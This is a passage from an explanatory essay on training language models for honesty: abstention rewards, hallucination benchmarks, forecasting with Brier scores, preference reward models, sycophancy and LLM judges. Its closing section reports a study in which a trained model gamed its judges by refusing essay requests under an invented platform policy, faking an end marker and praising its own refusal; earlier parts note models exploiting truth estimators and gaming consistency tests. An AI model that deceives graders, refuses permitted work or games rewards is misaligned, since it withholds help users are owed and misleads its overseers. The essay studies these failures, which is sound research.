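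The scoring weights determine how sure a model should be before it includes a claim in a long answer, just as the penalty for wrong answers does with short questions. If unsupported claims lose no points, every guess is worth including.

In a long answer, however, a model usually abstains by leaving something out, and the reader can't see the gap. A biography that omits a date of death because the model lacks that information looks the same as one that omits it to save space. A search can't support the statement "I don't know when she died", so this kind of reward doesn't encourage the model to write it.

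*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to write long answers without any searches during training. It rewards the model for covering the relevant facts and for stating only true ones. Nobody has a complete list of correct and relevant facts, so for the first reward the researchers prepare a checklist of facts that the original model can state and that they have verified. The second reward comes from a model trained to estimate whether claims are true.

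The checklist, like an answer key, puts the slow work at the start. It also supports honesty, because a model isn't penalized for leaving out facts it never learned. The truth estimate is riskier, since a model in training can learn which falsehoods the estimator rates as true. For the final evaluation, the researchers again check claims against retrieved evidence.

### Facts that reasoning can't supply

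A model that fails at a mathematics problem may solve it by working longer, because the problem contains everything it needs. But a model that didn't learn the date of an obscure treaty from text can't deduce the day from the question, though it may be able to narrow it down to the years after a certain war.

A reward for right answers therefore teaches different things in mathematics and in factual recall. A correct solution to a mathematics problem may contain a method that works on other problems, whereas a lucky guess about when a treaty was signed contains only a date. Training may help the model remember that date, but only the habit of naming a date carries over to questions about other treaties. This fits the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which training on mathematics improved calibration on SimpleQA but not accuracy.

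### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2025) tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty of 1 discussed earlier, with its 50% threshold. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose a model trained with GRPO samples two answers to a question, one an abstention and the other wrong. The two-way reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives them 0 and −1, which produces weights of +1 for the abstention and −1 for the wrong answer. In larger groups, the three-way reward encourages abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when the reverse is true.

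Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On each set, the models answered both from memory and with retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Documents | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
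| No | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | No extra training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model had to rely on memory, the two-way reward eliminated abstentions. It raised the share of right answers by 4.6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 10.2. The three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by about one point and the share of wrong answers by almost 33. The model trained with this reward was right 60% of the time when it answered, up from 38% before training.

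The three-way reward also raised accuracy with documents, though not for every model and by less than the two-way reward did. Qwen2.5-7B lost one point of accuracy with documents and four without them, although its wrong answers fell by more than two thirds in both cases.

The Llama model mostly abstained when it should have. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while models trained only for accuracy were wrong nearly every time. It still answered nearly all of the GSM8K word problems, which were not part of its training, abstaining on 2.7% and getting slightly more right than before.

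Wei and colleagues then changed the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2, so values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As the reward increased across these values, abstentions on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%.

They recommend 0, which achieved the best "truthfulness" score. But that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the same formula as the reward they recommend. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, about 52 to 49. The best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which the experiment can't determine.

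The grader mattered as much as the reward. When the team replaced its judge with a rule-based checker, the model learned to abstain on almost everything. It got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong and almost none right. A likely reason is that the checker rejected correct answers whose wording differed from the key, so the model lost points even when it answered correctly.

Like a reward for accuracy alone, TruthRL's reward gives a model no reason to say how sure it is when it does answer.

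### What current models do when they don't know

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of difficult questions from business, law, health, software and other fields. Models answer from memory, and the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores 0. When the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0.

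Scores have risen a lot since then. In the table, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score. "Neither" covers abstentions and partial answers, and rounding may shift some figures by a point.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16 | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |
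| Claude Fable 5.2, revised questions | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

Artificial Analysis tested the two Gemini models on the same questions and found them almost equally accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had twice the other model's net score just because it guessed less. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in a later Artificial Analysis ranking, but its wrong answers put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on net score.

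Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than both Gemini models, but it appears from Artificial Analysis' figures to have given slightly more wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5.2 leads the company's current ranking, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's improvement.

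Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, this is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but the tiny LFM3-1.7B comes third, at 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still do well on this measure by declining most of them.

The hallucination rate can also rise without any increase in wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20%. Another model also gets 10 wrong, but it gets 80 right and declines only 10, so its rate is 50%.

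### Knowing more and guessing less

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and 15th for avoiding hallucinations. Its hallucination rate was 48%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.8, according to figures quoted online. Since Fable 5 answered more questions correctly, those rates alone don't show that it gave more wrong answers.

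Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, without web search on four benchmarks: AA-Omniscience; SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA; 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions; and ECLeKTic, which covers twelve languages. Mythos 5 had much higher net scores than Opus 4.8 on all four, but Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of wrong answers on three of them because it abstained more when unsure.

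Mythos 5.1 went further in the same direction. Anthropic found that it abstained less than Mythos 5 on the public AA-Omniscience questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. This was an improvement by the usual accuracy measure, even though a user was more likely to get a false answer.

Even strong models can give many wrong answers on hard questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of results from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of 100Q-Hard correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

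Released models differ in both knowledge and training, so comparing them can't fully separate the effects of each. TruthRL offers a cleaner comparison, because Wei and colleagues gave the same training to Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and tested them on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Parameters | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.1% | 45.4% | 38.1% | 16.2% |
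| 7 billion | 49.0% | 38.4% | 50.4% | 17.3% |
| 32 billion | 56.2% | 27.1% | 58.2% | 18.2% |

Before training, the larger models gave far fewer wrong answers. Afterward, all three gave about the same number of wrong answers, and the larger ones answered more questions correctly. In this experiment, how many questions a model could answer depended on its ability, but how often it was wrong depended largely on the reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8 fit that pattern, though a model can also improve on both measures at once, as Fable 5.2 did.

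### Questions with a false premise

Some questions assume something false. Anthropic tests how models respond to them by asking about each false premise twice, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once in a question that assumes X exists ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. Opus 4.8 did best, followed by Mythos 5 and then Mythos Preview.

The ranking changed when Anthropic gave models science and mathematics problems along with a wrong answer proposed by the user. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were nearly tied, and both beat every Opus model in the comparison, even when the user pressed for the wrong answer. Greater ability helps a model resist the error because it can often work out the right answer. Readiness to admit ignorance matters more when the question is about an obscure term, because a model can't work out whether the term is real.

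The paired questions come closer to measuring honesty than an answer key does, because the direct question shows what the model takes to be true. A model that denies X exists and then explains how to use X contradicts its own answer. But the published score also counts it as a failure when a model accepts X both times, which may be an honest mistake. To separate dishonesty from ignorance, Anthropic would need to report how often models reject a premise when asked about it directly but accept it when a question assumes it.

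## Forecasting: answers that arrive late and partly by chance

If a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, anyone can see tomorrow whether it rained, and no one has to write an answer key. As Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) put it in *Future-as-Label*, "Time creates free supervision." But the answer can take months to arrive, and it depends partly on chance, so one dry day doesn't show that 70% was a bad forecast.

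### Scoring a probability

The usual grader for forecasts is the Brier score, which RLCR applies to a model's confidence in an answer. Here the probability is itself the answer. Let q be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (q − o)². If the true chance is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can avoid p(1 − p), which comes from chance, while (q − p)² is the same cost of misreporting as in RLCR. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the penalties are:

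| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, saying 70% gives a forecaster the lowest average penalty. But on any single event, a rival who says 100% has a 70% chance of getting the lower penalty. The honest forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 40 such events, or more than 300 if the rival says 60% instead.

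In forecasting, a model can't game the Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, the trick that Tan and colleagues found, because it doesn't choose whether the event happens. The score therefore works without an extra reward for being right.

The score also measures more than calibration. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on every rainy day and 0% on every dry day, and the other always forecasts 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first has an average penalty of 0 and the second has one of 0.25.

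A version of the scoring rule for questions with several possible answers can also reward abstaining. In an example from *FutureSim* (2026), a forecast gives the eventual Super Bowl winner 15% and another team 55%. This forecast scores below zero, so it does worse than an abstention, which scores exactly zero.

### Training on events that have already happened

Developers avoid the wait by using past events that happened after the model's training data ends. They pick a prediction date, give the model news from before that date, and score its forecast against the known outcome. This works only if nothing in the prompt or the choice of questions reveals the outcome.

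Suppose that in June a developer collects resolved questions of the form "Will this minister resign before the end of the year?" A resignation resolves the question as "yes" immediately, but it can't resolve as "no" until the end of December. Every such question in the June collection therefore has the answer "yes", and a model can learn to give that answer without learning anything about politics.

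Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took three precautions against such leaks in the test for *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They used only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, so early resolutions could not distort the sample. They set every prediction date in the test after the last training question had resolved. Because search services sometimes misdate articles, they also had OpenAI's o3 look for news that nobody could have known on the prediction date, and dropped the affected questions. In training, they showed the model each question only once, because repetition taught it the outcomes themselves.

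### A small model trained on Polymarket

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a chance of about 30%. The model read news headlines, reasoned and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. In later runs, the team added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

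Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one case it wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", although a probability of 1 leaves no room for having missed something. After the team removed the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

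The change brought a different problem, as some answers drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The team added penalties for both, and for giving no explanation. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the results were:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
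| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Both trained models were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model, but the market was far more accurate. The ReMax forecasts still contained some information that the market lacked. In a simulation, using them to bet one share on every question made $52 on a stake of $433, almost entirely from questions with a market price between 40% and 60%.

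### Why the division causes overconfidence

All the answers in a GRPO group are about the same event, so they share one outcome. Suppose the event has a true chance of 70%, and half the sampled answers say 70% while the other half say 90%. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, which puts the bolder forecast 0.04 above the group's average. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, which puts the bolder forecast 0.16 below. Without the division, the average weight on saying 90% is

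0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02

and training correctly favours 70%. But the standard deviation is 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Dividing by it turns the weights into +1 and −1, and the average becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

Training now favours a forecast of 90%. The Brier score discourages overconfidence by penalising rare errors heavily, but after the division those penalties are no larger than the frequent small gains. The same calculation favours 99% over 90%, so the forecasts keep moving toward certainty.

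Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first trained a very simple model on artificial events with known chances. With standard GRPO, it gave the highest available probability to every event with a chance above one half and the lowest to every event below. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

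Honest reporting provably gets the best Brier score on average, but that doesn't guarantee that a training algorithm will follow the average reward. Training can still produce a model that overstates what it knows, even when the reward is right.

### What forecasting practice improves

The forecasting company Mantic also left out the division when it trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" Mantic describes the method in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). Research agents first gathered information on each question. The model then described when the event might happen under several scenarios, and a program calculated the probability.

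The test used questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On its scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models that Mantic tested. Without the research and the scenario tools, training added only about 3 points. Most events in such tournaments don't happen, so a program could have scored 22.3 by answering every question with 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament.

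Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the months of the test tournament and the half year after it. The model could have learned something about the test events from outcomes in that period. Turtel and colleagues' rule on dates would have prevented this.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated research from judgment in *AlphaBet*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search a news archive and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them on several dates before the outcome. On later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score sums the errors across all possible answers, so the figures are higher than those for yes-or-no questions.

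The team then saved the articles the model had found before and after training, and had both versions forecast from each set. Given the same articles, the trained version's score was about 0.06 better. Using the articles found by the trained version improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the same version made the forecasts. Most of the gain therefore came from stating better probabilities on the same evidence, which is close to what honesty requires. Some of the gain came from a better default guess, since the trained version also scored 0.035 better with no articles.

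Ye and colleagues repeated the training with the division put back. Accuracy hardly changed, but the probabilities became too extreme.

### Is one outcome enough to learn from?

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) places forecasting in a "gray zone" between tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. Every properly specified question eventually gets a yes-or-no answer, but the ideal forecast is a probability. Even the perfect forecast for rolling a given number on a die, one in six, never gets the highest possible reward.

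To measure how much this matters, Levy trained a small Qwen model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded the first version for how close it came to the right answer. For the second, Levy treated the right answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so an answer of 70 became 100 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. The third version got a reward only for correct formatting. After 512 problems, the first version got about 75% of the original answers right. The version trained on random outcomes got about 65%, no better than the one rewarded only for formatting, which got about 67.5%.

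Levy's attempt to train on real outcomes also failed, because the models learned to answer 50% to every question. Levy then replaced the outcomes with current Polymarket prices for 512 heavily traded questions, and small Qwen models came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But a model trained this way learns to agree with the market even where the market is wrong. Its forecasts also depend on the accuracy of what it reads. When a summary wrongly reported that an event had already happened, one trained model answered 100% while the market price was 0.6%.

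Levy writes in a note added in October 2026 that the outcome experiments used GRPO with the division, which weakens their results. But the division may not explain the collapse to 50%, since it pushed forecasts toward 0% and 100% in the other experiments.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) reached a similar conclusion about single outcomes in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the winners of American football games in progress. Rewarding it with the Brier score against each game's result made its calibration worse. They blame the noise in single outcomes and a side effect of the training, which corrupted the model's reasoning until its forecasts no longer followed from it. A user who read that reasoning would be misled about why the model chose its number, and the Brier score would not reflect this.

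Their remedy was to replace the result of the game with the share of past teams in the same situation that went on to win, and to keep training from changing the reasoning. They did the latter either by having the model answer directly or by applying the updates only to the final forecast. When it answered directly, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. But a simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score, and such a table can be compiled only for situations that recur often, unlike a particular peace negotiation.

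Training on single outcomes can work despite their noise. Bereket and Leskovec, Turtel and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all did this and improved calibration or Brier scores once they had removed the division. Levy's mathematics experiment used only 512 problems, far fewer than Turtel and colleagues' 10,000 questions. Levy expects learning from outcomes to be possible but much slower.

### Models and expert forecasters

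The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on questions that resolve within months. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, Ben Wilson compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

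*AI forecasting in 2026*, an earlier Metaculus analysis, cautions against trusting claims of parity from studies that use events with known outcomes, because many of these studies report that information about the outcomes leaked. Live tournaments avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before the events.

ForecastBench is a live forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difference in questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using these old forecasts as the baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest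 because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same caveat and has planned a new round with human forecasters.

Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the market price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculates in *The Copier Line* that 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying that price. The benchmark's own test runs averaged about 52 points without the price and 68 with it, while copying it would have earned 71. Many models therefore made a good forecast worse by adjusting it. The leading AI system and the superforecasters both beat the copied price.

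### Forecasts that nobody can score

All of this evidence comes from precise questions that resolve soon. Ye and colleagues' longest-range category was anything more than 14 days ahead. Training can't reward a forecast about the world's population in 2080, because developers will have replaced the model decades before anyone knows the answer.

Conditional forecasts often can't be scored because the condition is never met. A model might give a 50% chance that unemployment will pass 6% if the central bank raises interest rates. If the bank doesn't raise them, nobody can score the forecast. Vague forecasts are hard to score because almost any outcome fits them. After a year of minor border incidents, two people can reasonably disagree about whether "tensions will probably remain high" came true.

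Consistency tests can find some errors without waiting for outcomes, by checking whether a model's forecasts fit together. Levy cites a benchmark by Paleka and colleagues that applies these tests to unresolved questions. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a treaty will be in force in 2060 and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%. Replacing them with 60% and 40% lowers the combined Brier penalty from 0.34 to 0.32 if the treaty is in force and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it isn't, so the original pair is worse either way.

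Similar tests work for dates and conditions. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2050 than by 2060. If a model gives a 40% chance that the bank will raise rates, and a 50% chance that unemployment will pass 6% if the bank does, the model should give a 20% chance that both will happen. If it gives 30%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but the test can't show which.

Like a test suite for code, a consistency test can reveal errors but can't prove that the answers are right. A model passes if it gives the treaty a 2% chance of being in force and a 98% chance of not being in force, and it also passes if it swaps the two numbers. Levy notes that models can game such tests. For example, a model can answer 50% to every question and its opposite, so that each pair adds up to 100% as required. Most vague forecasts can't be tested this way, because nobody can say exactly what the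 opposite of "tensions will probably remain high" would be.

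## Value judgments: what is rewarded when there is no answer key

Suppose a woman asks a model whether her 84-year-old father, who has fallen twice this winter, should move into a care home. A grader can look up the factual parts of the answer, such as what the home charges, whether a nurse works there at night and what public support he could get. Another part is a prediction, such as the chance that he will fall again within a year if he stays in his own house, which can be scored against what happens only if he does stay.

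The rest is a judgment about how much extra risk is worth accepting so that the father can live where he wants. Two doctors who agree on every fact and probability can still disagree about this, and no later event will show which of them was right. A fall in March wouldn't prove that staying had been a mistake, because he might prefer a risky year at home to a safe one elsewhere.

### What honesty can mean for a judgment

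A model can be honest about such a judgment even though there is no correct answer. It should give the reasons its advice depends on. If it mentions only safety, but its advice changes when the daughter says the home costs twice as much, its stated reasons were incomplete. It should also describe disagreement fairly, by putting the case for staying in terms its supporters would accept and by not calling the question settled when informed people are divided.

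Honesty also requires a model to judge like cases alike. If it recommends a move for a father, it should recommend one for a mother in the same condition, or name the difference that matters. Its recommendation also shouldn't change to suit the listener. If the daughter wants the move and her brother opposes it, the model should give them both the same recommendation from the same facts.

The tone can differ, though. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, in which a model's judgment shifts with signals from the user, from social sycophancy. The latter includes excessive praise and validation, and can occur without any change in judgment. A model can tell the brother that his worry is understandable and still recommend the move.

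A tester can check whether a model changes its advice to suit the person asking, without knowing the right advice, by sending the same facts once in the brother's name and once in the sister's. This test, like the consistency tests for forecasts, can expose a fault but can't show that the advice is good, because a model that told every family to choose a care home would pass.

### Scores that predict people's choices

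To turn people's choices between answers into a reward model, developers fit a function r that gives every answer a number. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, describe the usual method, which relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

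The score therefore measures how often people like the raters would pick an answer, so on a value question it is closer to a vote than a test. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that recommends moving, and 40% prefer an equally careful one that recommends staying. The fitted score for the "move" answer is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If 99% preferred it, the gap would be 4.6. But standard GRPO removes this difference in size by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With four sampled answers of each kind, every "move" answer gets a weight of +1 and every "stay" answer gets −1 in both cases. A narrow majority then pushes the model as hard as a near-unanimous one, and the model may learn to present a divided question as settled.

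Anything else that raters like also raises the score, and the best-studied example is agreement with the user. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that this problem is inherent in the method and that no amount of preference data can solve it, because raters must reduce many considerations to one choice and agreement looks like quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also attributes the model's increased agreement to a biased reward learned from people's comparisons, but it treats the bias as correctable. Its remedy prevents training from increasing the model's agreement with users' stances, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

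*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong the preference for agreement is. A judge rated how far each answer in three public collections of comparisons sided with the user. HH-RLHF contains choices by paid raters, Chatbot Arena votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment, which was designed to study differing values, choices by people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

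| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since people should prefer an answer that accepts a valid claim. The near-zero figures for Community Alignment also suggest that comparisons don't always favour agreement. The result seems to depend on who compares the answers and what they are asked to look for. But in Chatbot Arena the preference was strongest for moral claims that the judge considered invalid, which is where agreement does the most harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these collections, so the figures don't show how much sycophancy training on each one would produce.

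### Rewards based on a reference answer

Instead of asking people to compare answers, developers can collect one good answer to each question and reward the model for reaching it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, presented a way to do this at the ICLR conference without any judge. The model reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. A program then replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer y* and calculates how likely the model was to write it:

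reward = π(y* | x, z)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer. If its reasoning would lead it to that answer 80% of the time, the reward is 0.8. A checker that accepted only that exact answer would give a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average reward is the same, but the probability is a less noisy reward.

Zhou and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model this way and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for a version trained with a small judge. Accuracy rose from 31.4% to 37.3% in law and from 48.7% to 54.9% in philosophy.

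All of these test questions have answer keys, and the team kept only training questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens. The method would work badly on a paragraph of advice, because even if the model gave each of 100 words a 50% chance, the probability of that exact paragraph would be about 10⁻³⁰. Developers would have to shorten the reference answer to a verdict such as "move" or "stay".

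The reward would then measure how strongly the reasoning points to the verdict of whoever wrote the reference. Suppose 60% of experts would write "move" about a case like the father's. Balanced reasoning that leaves the model 60% inclined to write "move" earns, on average,

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

while one-sided reasoning that makes it certain to write "move" earns 0.6. The model can therefore raise its score by leaving out the case for staying. A related method called JEPO rewards the logarithm of the same probability. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so it would favour the 60% inclination. But Zhou and colleagues cite findings that JEPO trails training with an ordinary checker.

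In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (ACL 2026), Su, Yu and colleagues use a judge to compare the model's answer with the reference. The judge returns a probability instead of a strict yes or no, so a differently worded answer can still earn a reward. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, they trained a model of the same size to beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times larger, by 8.6%. The gains extended to seven benchmarks unlike the training data. A 2025 version of the work covered medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education.

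The case for trusting the judge is that strong language models closely agree with human evaluators about whether an answer is correct, provided that both can see a reference. This is good evidence that judges can tell when an answer matches the reference, but it doesn't show that the reference is a good standard. If one geriatrician wrote all the references on care homes, the model could raise its score by learning that doctor's priorities. It would get no credit for reporting that other geriatricians disagree.

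### Training a judge where answers are known

Many questions have no reference answer. In work from March 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues tried to train a judge that doesn't need one. They had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer difficult mathematics problems, and a stronger model labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. They then trained the larger Qwen3-32B to predict these labels without a reference, writing out its analysis first. The judge received a reward of 1 for a matching label and 0 otherwise, so its training was a form of RLVR.

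Next, they used the judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems without reference answers. The table gives average scores on five mathematics competitions.

| Grader used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Best of three reward models | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 |

The small model also improved on physics problems, from 15.6 to 18.8, although its training contained only mathematics. But a mathematics problem has a right answer even when the judge isn't given it, so these results don't show that the judge could assess advice.

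To train Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, Aggarwal and colleagues had it compare pairs of its own answers. They did not use the judge they had trained on mathematics, and they left training a judge for open-ended requests to future work. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult and creative requests, the model's score for creative writing rose from 6.9 to 14.7. GPT-4.1 graded the test, so the increase shows that the model learned to write answers that another language model rates more highly.

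The same study gives a reason not to choose judges by their accuracy on a fixed test. The team trained two more judges on answers from other models, and both became more accurate on answers like those. But Qwen3-1.7B scored 41.1 and 40.4 when trained with these judges, slightly worse than with the untrained judge.

### A model that learned to deceive its judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* how badly a judge's approval can mislead. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then used each judge to train other models, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

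Models trained with judges that scored immediately soon earned nearly the highest possible reward, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but models trained with that judge still exploited it.

Judges that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem, because gpt-oss-120b also gave high grades to the models they trained. But Liu and colleagues read the answers of one such model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and found that it had learned to get high grades with a trick. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, it refused, citing an invented platform policy against such essays. It then added a false end-of-response marker and a note praising the refusal as correct. It used this strategy in all 100 answers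 the team inspected.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the model beat the baseline system about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it. Anyone could have checked that the invented policy was false. The training rewarded it because the judges didn't check, and the result looked sound because a second judge had the same weakness.

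### Answers that change with the listener

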